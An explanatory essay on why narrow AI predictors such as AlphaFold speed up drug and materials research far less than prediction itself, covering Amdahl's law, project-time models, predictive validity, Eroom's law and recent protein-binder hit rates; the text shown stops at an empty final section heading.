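# Experimental and human bottlenecks on science accelerated by narrow AI

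## From a prediction to a usable result

Scientists now use AI systems to predict things they once had to find out in a laboratory, such as the shape of a protein, how tightly a drug molecule will bind to it, or whether a crystal will be stable. The prediction takes seconds or minutes, but turning it into a medicine or a battery takes years, because people still have to make the thing, test it, get permission to sell it and learn to manufacture it. A step that limits a whole process in this way is called a bottleneck, and speeding up the other steps adds little while it stays slow. How much AI speeds up science depends heavily on where the bottlenecks are and whether AI can ease them.

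### Narrow predictors and general agents

A narrow predictor is an AI system trained for one kind of scientific prediction or design. Some score a molecule that a chemist already has, and others generate new molecules that are likely to score well. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) count both as prediction in *AI in Science*, since generating a molecule that should bind is a kind of guess about binding.

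The best-known narrow predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes the method. The software first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these relatives, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network exchanges this evidence between two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids, and adjusts the pairs towards distances that are consistent with a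 single three-dimensional shape. A second network places each amino acid in space, and AlphaFold then repeats the whole calculation using its own output. It also gives a confidence score for each position.

In CASP14, a blind test in 2020 on protein structures that experimenters had recently solved but not yet made public, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Solving one structure by experiment takes months to years. AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids and about two hours for one of 2,500, plus the time for the database search. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of laboratory work, experimental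 structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list more than 241 million predicted structures now in the public database.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the search turns up fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that it is much weaker on proteins that owe their shape to contact with different proteins. In March 2026 the database's hosts and their partners extended it to pairs of identical proteins. They had calculated 30 million complexes of all kinds. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that they added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions and kept another 18 million separate as less certain. AlphaFold also depends on the slow experimental work it bypasses, because its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive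 where experimenters deposit solved structures.

A general agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out many kinds of task with tools. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, distinguish general from narrow AI in the same way and use AlphaFold as their example of narrow AI. A general agent's tools can include narrow predictors. For example, an agent could run AlphaFold, read the literature on the protein, write an experimental protocol and send it to a self-driving laboratory, where robots run the experiments and software chooses the next ones.

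### The steps for a drug and for a material

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Biologists look for genetic or biochemical evidence that links the two, and then, as *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains, they have to confirm that changing the target's activity would help. Chemists then look for hits, which are molecules that show any binding to the target. They cannot test every candidate, because there are between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ drug-like molecules of up to 30 atoms, according to *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design*.

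A hit usually makes a poor drug. As a rule of thumb, it works at micromolar concentrations and tends to act on other proteins too, according to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*. Chemists make and test variants until they have a lead, which is reasonably selective and works at nanomolar concentrations, about a thousand times lower. They also have to get it to dissolve, reach the right tissue and stay in the body long enough. The whole discovery stage takes about six years, according to The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*.

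Tests in cells and animals take another two to three years. Their usefulness depends heavily on their predictive validity, meaning how closely a test's ranking of drugs matches how the same drugs would rank in patients. Regulators have begun to accept some cell-based, organ-chip and computer methods, which they call new approach methodologies, to replace or reduce animal tests. They accept each method for a stated context of use, the exact question on which its results count as evidence.

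The human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, Phase 2 looks for first evidence of benefit, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in a large group. Each trial measures an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the drug worked. Sometimes this is a surrogate endpoint, an early marker such as tumour shrinkage used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. Between phases the company can change the dose, the patients or the trial design, but not the molecule. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately one-sided essay, bases much of its case on this restriction, arguing that AI can help a drug succeed only before the first patient takes it. After Phase 3 the regulator reviews the evidence for six to twelve months. Manufacturing has no fixed place in this sequence, and the fastest companies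 scale up production during the trials, knowing that they will lose the money if the drug fails.

Estimates of how long the human stage takes differ a lot. The Scientist gives four to seven years for the three phases. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, a white paper from the trial company IQVIA, Smith, Hart and colleagues found a median of about eight years from the start of Phase 1 to the first approval anywhere, for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a 2025 median of 10 years for whole development programmes. Eight to ten years is probably the better guide, because both figures come from tracking real programmes and include the waiting between trials.

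This stage has recently become longer. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer in Applied Clinical Trials, puts its length at 8.9 years in 2024 and reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. It is not obvious that a better molecule would have shortened enrollment or the gaps between trials.

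Some drugs go much faster. Smith and colleagues describe sotorasib, Amgen's drug for a genetically defined group of lung cancers, which took about 2.8 years from Phase 1 to approval. Amgen expanded the first trial directly into a larger one once the drug seemed to work. Tumours responded in about 36% of patients, and the US regulator approved the drug on that surrogate endpoint, requiring confirmatory trials afterwards.

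A new material follows a similar path with fewer required legal approvals. A predictor outputs a crystal structure that should be stable and have some useful property. Chemists then have to find a recipe that produces it (synthesis), confirm that they made it, and measure how it behaves (characterisation). Next comes scale-up, the move from grams in a laboratory to reliable, affordable industrial production. The last step is qualification, in which the customer or a standards body checks that the material holds up in the real product. Materials have no standard timetable like the one for drugs. Once a recipe exists, making and measuring one sample can take hours or days, while scale-up and qualification usually take years.

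### Four things that people call speed

Claims that AI makes research faster can refer to latency, throughput, success rate or cost, and improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

Latency is the time one experiment takes from start to result. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry set-up that ran 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in 8 days, where manual work would have taken about half a day per experiment. They count this as a speed-up of about 40x. But 688 experiments in batches of 16 make 43 batches, and if these ran one after another around the clock, each took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day. So nearly all of the 40x is throughput, and a chemist who needed one particular result would have waited about as long as before. They also cite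 an automated materials platform that did reduce latency, reportedly cutting sintering, the heating step that fuses a powder into a solid, from between two and six hours to 10 minutes.

Some latency can't be shortened because biology, chemistry or the need for follow-up sets how long a step takes. Finding out whether patients are still well after two years takes two years, even with more staff or better planning.

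The success rate is the share of candidates that reach the end of development. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts it at 6.7% for drugs that enter Phase 1, down from 7.9% three years earlier, or about 15 entrants for each approval. AI may be helping in Phase 1, where IQVIA (2026) reports a 75% success rate for AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies. Doubling the overall rate would roughly double the number of new drugs per trial programme started. A disease for which many drugs have failed would probably get its first working treatment earlier, though no given drug would reach patients sooner.

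Cost is a separate problem from duration. *Trained Immunity*, a review of drug development for one branch of immunology, gives the usual figures of 10 to 15 years and around $2.6 billion per drug. If trials became cheaper, companies could run more of them at once, but each might still take as long.

### The argument and where it could fail

The case for expecting only a modest overall speed-up from narrow predictors has four premises and a conclusion:

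1. Narrow predictors make good proposals cheap.
2. Someone still has to validate the proposals, which means testing them against the physical world in a laboratory, a patient or a factory.
3. Validation does not get much faster because the proposal is better.
4. People and institutions have to absorb the results, by judging them, paying for the next step, approving them and changing how they work.
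5. So the whole process speeds up far less than the prediction step does.

AlphaFold is strong evidence for the first premise, at least where a predictor has plenty of data to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. They call AlphaFold arguably the main proof that AI can help with the design stage, but add that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the productivity of the whole process.

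The second premise holds for drugs and materials but not for all of science. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that software such as Lean can check formal mathematical proofs automatically, which has removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics. No comparable check exists for whether a molecule is safe in people. Fields may therefore accelerate at quite different rates.

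The third premise is more open to dispute. Sotorasib, which had a strong, early, measurable effect, got through validation in about a third of the usual time, so it is a partial counterexample. Accurate predictions could also shorten validation by letting researchers skip some experiments, even if no single test became quicker. Because the premise is worded as "not much faster", the dispute is over how common such cases are and how much time they save.

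On the fourth premise, Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, and all eight named the scientific community's assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. The sample is small, but the researchers were fairly open to AI elsewhere, and found it plausible that it would strongly accelerate the writing, reviewing and publishing of papers.

General agents might also falsify premise 3 or premise 4. A protein-structure predictor can't recruit patients or prepare a regulatory filing, but an agent might do a good part of both. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could match patients to trials by screening their health records, and O'Dwyer hopes it will shrink the idle time between trials. An agent that did these things would leave premise 3 true, since validation would be faster for reasons unrelated to the quality of the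 molecule. It would still undermine the conclusion, which needs validation to stay slow, whatever the reason. The size of the effect depends largely on how much of those eight to ten years is queueing and paperwork and how much is time that can't be shortened.

In a 2025 literature review, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that the general-purpose AI available at the time could speed up biomedical research tasks by about 2x. For future systems, they estimated maximum speedups of 25x for physical tasks and 100x for cognitive ones, but warned that biological constraints, infrastructure, data access and human oversight could severely limit the gains. The people they interviewed doubted that designing and running experiments would become much faster.

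Forecasts for science as a whole are even further apart. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who thinks AI could cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who excluded changes to the process of science from a ten-year growth estimate because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely" within the decade.

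## How much one faster step shortens a whole project

Making one step 100 times faster can't save more time than the step used to take. Hebenstreit and colleagues build a simple model of research projects on this fact:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is time spent on work that better tools can speed up, and the acceleration factor is how many times faster they make that work. Non-compressible time stays the same whatever the tools. If a project has 10 compressible months and 2 non-compressible ones, making the compressible work 10 times faster would shorten the project from 12 months to 3. However fast that work became, the project would still take at least 2 months.

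### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. In the 1960s many people expected faster computing to come from connecting many processors and splitting the work between them. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to run one after another. A machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors handled the other work. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

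The 1967 paper contains no equations. The usual modern version is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the step took, and s is how many times faster the step has become. Dividing the old total time by the new one in Hebenstreit and colleagues' formula gives the same expression. As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches a limit of 1 ÷ (1 − f).

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, considers a step assumed, for illustration, to take 20% of the total time. Making the step twice as fast speeds up the whole process by 1.11x, making it 20x faster gives 1.235x, and making it infinitely fast gives 1.25x. So making an already fast predictor faster adds very little to the overall speedup.

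### A three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply their formula to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory, 3 of them non-compressible. They combine three speeds for each kind of work:

| | Physical work unaided | Physical work 2x faster | Physical work 25x faster |
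|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unaided | 36.0 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24.0 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

If a project needs 24 months of cognitive work and then 12 months of laboratory work, making the cognitive work 100x faster cuts it to about a week. The laboratory work still takes 12 months, so the project takes 12.2 months and the overall speed-up is just under 3x. Instant cognitive work would give exactly 3x. Speeding up only the laboratory work by 25x would give about 1.5x, because the cognitive work would still take 24 months.

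With both speed-ups at their maximum, the cognitive work takes 0.24 months, the compressible laboratory work 0.36 and the waiting 3, for a total of 3.6 months. The project is then 10x faster, and waiting has gone from about 8% of its length to about 83%. Even infinitely fast AI and robots could make the project only 12x faster.

The 10x figure depends on assuming that 3 of the 12 laboratory months cannot be shortened. If 6 could not be, the same AI would give a speedup of about 5.6x, and if none of the 12 could be, 2.9x. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore expect smaller gains in fields that depend on whole animals than in those that rely on cells in dishes or on computation.

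### Where the 2x, 25x and 100x come from

To choose the factors, Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed literature up to March 2025 and extracted 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, 8 for cognitive tasks and 12 for physical ones. Most values fell into two clusters, one below about 3x and the other above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. The 2x came from the lower cluster. The other two factors, for a future AI that does expert-level research with little supervision, came from the upper cluster. The 25x for physical tasks is near the low end of that cluster's physical values, and the 100x for cognitive tasks is below all of its cognitive values.

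These choices are cautious relative to the reported numbers, but those numbers are unreliable. Three of the five low cognitive values come from consulting, professional writing and programming rather than science. The three high values compare an AI's running time with a human time from a separate source. For example, one compares the 8 minutes that the AI system PaperQA2 took to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors reported for such articles.

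A self-driving laboratory for protein engineering accounts for three of the 12 physical values. Only one comes from a real test, in which the project took six months, including shipping delays, instead of six to twelve, a speed-up of 1–2x. The other two are projections by the laboratory's developers, who suggested that better planning could cut the time to two months (3–6x) and continuous operation to one or two weeks (15–50x).

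A single task can also speed up far more than the project that contains it. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments remotely for customers, claims to produce publication-quality data 90x faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. It says the time to publication falls only about 2x, from 1.96 years to one year. These are the vendor's own figures, but they are about what Amdahl's law would predict if data collection took half of the original time.

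It is also unclear whether 2x was right for the whole project. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week with AI. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours' work in 33, a speedup of about 1.2x. This estimate averages light and heavy users, so it doesn't measure what the best systems can do, and AI has improved a lot since the review's cut-off in March 2025. 2x is probably too low for many single cognitive tasks today, but too high for the average scientist's week. Hall's article on the same survey, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory, and laboratory work limits the gain from faster thinking in the 36-month example.

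### What eight researchers reported

The eight senior researchers in the study by Hebenstreit and colleagues each answered an online questionnaire about one biomedical project they had led from idea to publication. The projects lasted 36 to 118 months and averaged 72 months, twice as long as the hypothetical project. Cognitive tasks took 73% of the time, close to the 67% in the example.

All seven respondents who answered thought the maximum speed-up of 100x was too high for designing experiments. Seven of eight thought 100x was also too high for generating hypotheses, and seven of eight thought the 25x maximum was too high for running experiments. But five of eight found 100x plausible for data analysis, and four of eight found it plausible for preparing manuscripts. Respondents saw the published speed-ups before answering, and were asked to imagine that ethics committees, reviewers and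 editors all used the same powerful AI. One respondent expected to be wrong about most of the estimates.

Two of them called assimilation by the scientific community a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one, so their agreement was a little weaker than the phrase "critical bottleneck" in the paper's abstract suggests. They disagreed much more about biological and physical time limits, which they rated from insignificant to crucial, probably because their projects differed. One who chose "crucial" had to draw blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after an intervention.

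The 73% figure is somewhat doubtful because it includes publication and ethics approval as cognitive work. These took about 16 of the 72 months, and much of that time is spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although another study found that reviewers spend only about six hours on each review in a round. On the survey's averages, making all cognitive tasks 100x faster, with laboratory work unchanged, would speed up the project by about 3.5x. If publication and approval took as long as they do now, the speedup would be about 2x.

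### What a narrow predictor would save

All of this concerns general-purpose AI, which might help with every cognitive task. A narrow predictor usually speeds up one or two. The survey's data allow a rough estimate of the most that this could save, by asking how much faster the average project would be if a given step took no time at all:

| Step | Average time | Share of project | Highest possible speed-up |
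|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | 3.8 months | 5% | 1.05x |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 months | 6% | 1.07x |
| Both of these | 8.4 months | 12% | 1.13x |
| Analysing data | 12.4 months | 17% | 1.21x |
| Running experiments | 19.9 months | 27% | 1.38x |
| All cognitive tasks | 52.5 months | 73% | 3.64x |

A predictor that proposes molecules or proteins to test would mostly help with the first two steps. If it made both instantaneous, a six-year project would take about five years and four months. The benefit varies between projects. One respondent spent 12 of 66 months designing experiments, so removing that step would have made the project 1.22 times as fast.

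Blekhman makes the same argument in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, using an assumed share of project time. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. In the survey, these two steps took about 9% of project time, nearly double Blekhman's figure, but even reducing that time to zero would speed up the whole project by no more than 1.10x.

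The maximum speedup is somewhat larger in drug development, because discovery takes up about a third of the time to approval. Removing that whole stage would make the process about 1.5x faster, but a predictor can't remove all of it, since chemists still have to make and test the molecules.

These are calculated upper limits, not measured effects. There is little direct evidence even for AlphaFold 2, released in 2021. In a report on it, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) notes that robust evidence of AI's systemic effects on science is limited.

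### Steps that overlap, repeat or disappear

The formula adds up the steps as if each began when the last one ended. But if a team analyses early data while later experiments are still running, instant analysis might not shorten the project at all, and the ceilings above would be too high. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out both parallel work and idle time, and believe the two omissions partly cancel out. This is a guess, and the balance probably differs a lot between laboratories.

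The formula still works for a project that goes through four rounds of design and testing, because the times add up, but only if AI leaves the number of rounds unchanged. One of the eight researchers described 12 months of experiments aimed at optimising the wrong thing. Avoiding that mistake would have saved more time than the average project spent on hypothesis generation and experiment design combined. The same researcher was unsure whether an AI with human-level judgement would have noticed the mistake, and warned that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than a human one.

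Some delays are missing from the model altogether. Its nine tasks run from reading the literature to publication, so they exclude getting the money. Blekhman puts the wait for a grant at 12 to 18 months from submission to award, which is three to five times as long as the whole accelerated project of 3.6 months. (One grant can pay for several projects, so not every project would have to wait this long.)

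Slow steps can sometimes be shortened, though. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this largely by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI wasn't the source of the speed-up, which seems right. It also shows that some of the time that looks fixed to an outside laboratory is actually spent waiting for facilities, approvals or staff.

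The formula measures how long one project takes, so it misses gains in throughput. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, treating new human judgement as the part that doesn't speed up, and contrasts that law with Gustafson's. Under Gustafson's law, people use extra processors, or AI agents, to handle more problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner. In the 36-month example at maximum acceleration, active work falls from 33 months to 0.6. With enough equipment, animals and worthwhile questions, a team that started new projects during the waiting periods could in principle complete about 55 times as many, though each would still take 3.6 months. Codreanu and colleagues find some sign of this pattern today, since scientists mostly put the time they save into more research, and report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

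Hebenstreit and colleagues also deliberately leave out the use of computation to replace laboratory experiments and the use of AI to choose fewer experiments. This is a serious omission for narrow predictors. When AlphaFold supplies a structure that would have taken a team months to solve in the laboratory, it removes the physical work and any waiting that came with it. If a predictor let the team in the 36-month example skip half of its experiments, and that also halved the non-compressible time, the fully accelerated project would take about 1.9 months instead of 3.6. This calculation assumes that predictors rank candidates well enough to justify skipping that many tests.

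## When better prediction means fewer experiments

The best argument for narrow predictors is probably that they let researchers skip tests. How much this helps depends on whether a predictor's ranking of candidates matches results in patients or only in laboratory tests.

### Testing candidates in order

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models research as a search through a huge set of possible designs, such as all the molecules that might bind to a protein. A predictor gives each design a probability of success. The model assumes that all tests have the same cost and all successes have the same payoff. The researcher tests the designs from most to least likely to succeed, and stops at the first success or when the expected payoff from the next test is less than its cost.

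If q₁ is the first design's chance of success, q₂ the second's and so on, then:

chance that the search succeeds = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

average number of tests = 1 + (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + …

Each term in the second line is the chance that the search gets as far as that test.

Suppose a success is worth ten times the cost of a test, so a design is worth testing if it has at least a 10% chance of working. A predictor gives the top three designs chances of 30%, 20% and 10%, and all the others less. Testing those three in order until one works succeeds about 50% of the time and takes 2.3 tests on average. A better predictor might give the best design 50% and the next 10%, and rule out the rest. The search would then succeed 55% of the time and take 1.5 tests on average, about a third fewer.

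Better prediction can also lead to more testing. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it can make more designs worth testing, so researchers keep going for longer before they give up. Projects that nobody would have started might also become worthwhile. Total demand for tests could therefore rise even as the number of tests per discovery falls, which may help explain the growing backlog of hypotheses that Codreanu and colleagues found.

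The model also leaves out delay at first. If each test takes years, testing one design at a time is too slow, and companies have to test several at once. They then pay for every test, including those that an early success would have made unnecessary. In the example with the weaker predictor, a company testing in parallel would drop the third design, because it would be the only success just 5.6% of the time. A company testing in sequence would keep the design, because it would pay for the third test only if the first two failed.

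Agrawal and colleagues find that it makes sense to run slow tests in parallel and fast tests in sequence. Faster testing is worth more to a laboratory that works in sequence, because it saves time at every step. They conclude that prediction and testing are complements, meaning that each raises the return on the other. They also conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity, such as robotic laboratories.

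They also assume that a positive test is always right. This is reasonable if the goal is a protein that binds to another protein, but not for medicines, since most drugs that enter Phase 1 fail despite doing well in earlier tests.

### When the tests can be wrong

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, give each drug candidate two scores. The first is its result on a test, such as how much it shrinks tumours in mice. The second is how useful it would be in patients, which nobody knows until the trials are over. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the predictive validity of the test is the correlation between them across all candidates. The test ranks candidates perfectly at a correlation of 1 and no better than chance at 0.

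Researchers take forward every candidate whose test score exceeds a decision threshold. A candidate is good if its usefulness exceeds a second threshold. Good candidates that pass the test are true positives, and any others that pass are false positives. Because each later stage costs more per candidate, companies want as large a share as possible of the candidates they take forward to be true positives.

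They can get there by testing more candidates and accepting a smaller fraction of them, or by using a test that correlates better with the outcome. Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can do as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many. The table below applies their model to an illustrative case in which 1 candidate in 100 is good:

| Correlation | Fraction taken forward | Share of these that are good |
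|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 35% |

A simpler calculation, also only an illustration, shows why the effect is so large. In this model, a candidate that scores 3 standard deviations above average on the test is on average 3 times the correlation above average in real usefulness. So:

expected true value of the top-ranked candidate = correlation × expected maximum of N draws

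The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is only slightly higher, at about 3.85. Multiplying these figures by the correlation between score and true value gives the expected true value of the best-scoring candidate. At a correlation of 0.4, that is about 1.30 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 candidates and about 1.54 with 10,000. Raising the correlation to 0.5 gives about 1.62 with only 1,000 candidates. A company would have to test about 23,000 candidates to match that at a correlation of 0.4.

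How many more candidates it takes to match an improvement in the test depends a lot on how good the test already is. By the same calculation, going from 0.2 to 0.3 helps roughly as much as testing 1,000 times as many candidates, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only about as much as testing 4 times as many. Testing more candidates is therefore reasonable once a test is good, but mostly wasteful when it is bad.

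A fairly strong objection to applying this to AI is that a computer can score far more candidates than any laboratory could test. At a correlation of 0.4, the top scorer among a billion candidates would have an expected true value of about 2.4, well above 1.62, so scoring enough candidates could make up for mediocre validity. But this only works if the correlation stays at 0.4 among the most extreme scores. It probably doesn't, because predictors tend to make their largest errors on molecules unlike those in their training data, and a search through a billion will turn up many such molecules.

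The model also leaves out the cost of raising the correlation by 0.1. That increase might cost much more than a 100-fold increase in volume, or be impossible for some diseases. Scannell and Bosley's results apply mainly to discovery and animal testing, where good candidates are rare. They expect different numbers for late trials, where many of the remaining drugs work.

Running several mediocre tests in a row is a poor substitute for running one good one. In one example, each test passes the top 10% of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one found, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 require screening 70 and still leave a larger share of false positives. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if its results mostly repeat the first test's and are only weakly related to outcomes in patients. This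 could easily happen when a design pipeline filters candidates through several AI models trained on the same data, since the models are likely to share errors.

### Eroom's law

Scannell and Bosley built the model to explain why drug research had become so expensive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, so the cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because computing had instead become exponentially cheaper.

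The tools of drug discovery improved in the same decades. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that a chemist's yearly output of new molecules rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and that the labour needed to work out a protein structure by X-ray crystallography fell to less than a thousandth of what it had been. If a shortage of candidates or structures had been the main bottleneck, drugs should have become cheaper to discover.

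One hypothesis is that the most predictive disease models fall out of use because they lead to effective drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs, which left little reason to look for more. Research moved to diseases with less predictive models, which stayed in use because they never produced a cure. Even a small fall in the average validity of models could then cancel out a large increase in the number of drug candidates tested.

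*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, adds some cases that fit this account. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. This was more productive than the screens of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which tested around 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets. In hepatitis C drug research, by contrast, testing improved. Drugs that act directly on the virus were impractical to develop until researchers found a way to make its genetic material replicate reliably in cell cultures, which gave them a test that matched the disease.

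Cancer is an intermediate case. From the 1950s, researchers selected chemotherapy drugs mainly by testing them on fast-growing cancer cells. The drugs worked well against fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most slow-growing tumours. The tests were valid for a small group of cancers, but researchers used them to select drugs for nearly all cancers.

These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but nobody has measured how much of Eroom's law it explains. A drug that fails in mice almost never reaches patients, so researchers can't find out whether it would have worked. Other causes include tighter regulation, a habit of responding to problems by spending more, and competition from a growing stock of good, cheap older drugs. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said that these explanations, which he had proposed earlier, were still broadly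 correct for the period up to 2010. He also said that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since then.

### What design models get right

Narrow predictors have clearly reduced the number of tests needed to find a protein that binds to a target. Researchers measure this with the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports typical hit rates below 1% for earlier methods, and below 0.01% for some targets. *MoLRSI* (2026) uses data on 901,670 small proteins designed for 14 targets. Of these proteins, 1,565 were positives, or about 1 in 576.

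Hit rates are now often above 10%. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports that the model Chai-2 achieved a 16% hit rate with about 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. At that rate, a laboratory would need about six tests on average to find its first binder. Hit rates vary between targets, so 20 designs may not be enough for a difficult one.

The ranking is also informative, as the search model requires. Anthropic had its Claude models run open-source design and structure-prediction software against 16 targets without human input into the design decisions, and two outside laboratories tested the results. In the 15 cases with interpretable measurements, 27% of all 1,320 designs bound, compared with 49% of the designs Claude had ranked first. A laboratory with time for only one test per target would have nearly doubled its chance of success by testing the top-ranked design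 instead of a random one. Claude, a general agent, did this ranking using narrow predictors as tools.

Comparing hit rates across papers is difficult, because the rate depends heavily on the target and on what counts as a hit:

- *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 small proteins designed to bind PD-L1, a common target of cancer immunotherapy, did so (83%). For a different target and a type of small antibody, 4 of the 9 designs that the laboratory could produce in usable form bound.
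- *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) reports a measurable binding strength for 42% of 190 designs. These were new versions of one loop in an existing antibody, which is an easier problem than starting from nothing. The best bound about five times more tightly than the original.
- *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a target for which an earlier set of 30 designs had produced no binders. An AI agent generated up to 1,000 designs, and the laboratory tested 89. Six bound at submicromolar concentrations, a hit rate of 6.7%, and counting all the binders would raise it to about 10%.

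Some of the improvement in prediction comes from running more experiments. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target, and used the laboratory results from each round to plan the next. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, the hit rate rose from 0% to 26% and then 42%. For myoglobin, a muscle protein, it went from 10% to 4% and then 34%. It dipped after the researchers removed designs that stuck to the test material instead of the protein. The agents outperformed predictors that had no such feedback, but they needed nearly 1,700 tests across the two targets to do so.

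Hit rates also tend to fall when the test is closer to the intended use. In the Bits to Binders competition, described in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, teams designed proteins to help engineered immune cells recognise cancer cells. The organisers tested whether the proteins made the immune cells multiply in response to the target, not just whether the proteins bound to it. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) succeeded. Teams' rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, so the low overall rate was partly due to the design methods, not only the harder test.

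*AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* lists flexible targets, biased data and poorly calibrated confidence among the problems that still make purely computational ranking unreliable. Even so, cutting the number of tests from hundreds to perhaps ten removes much of the laboratory screening at the start of drug discovery, though not the years of work that follow a hit.

### From binding to benefit in patients

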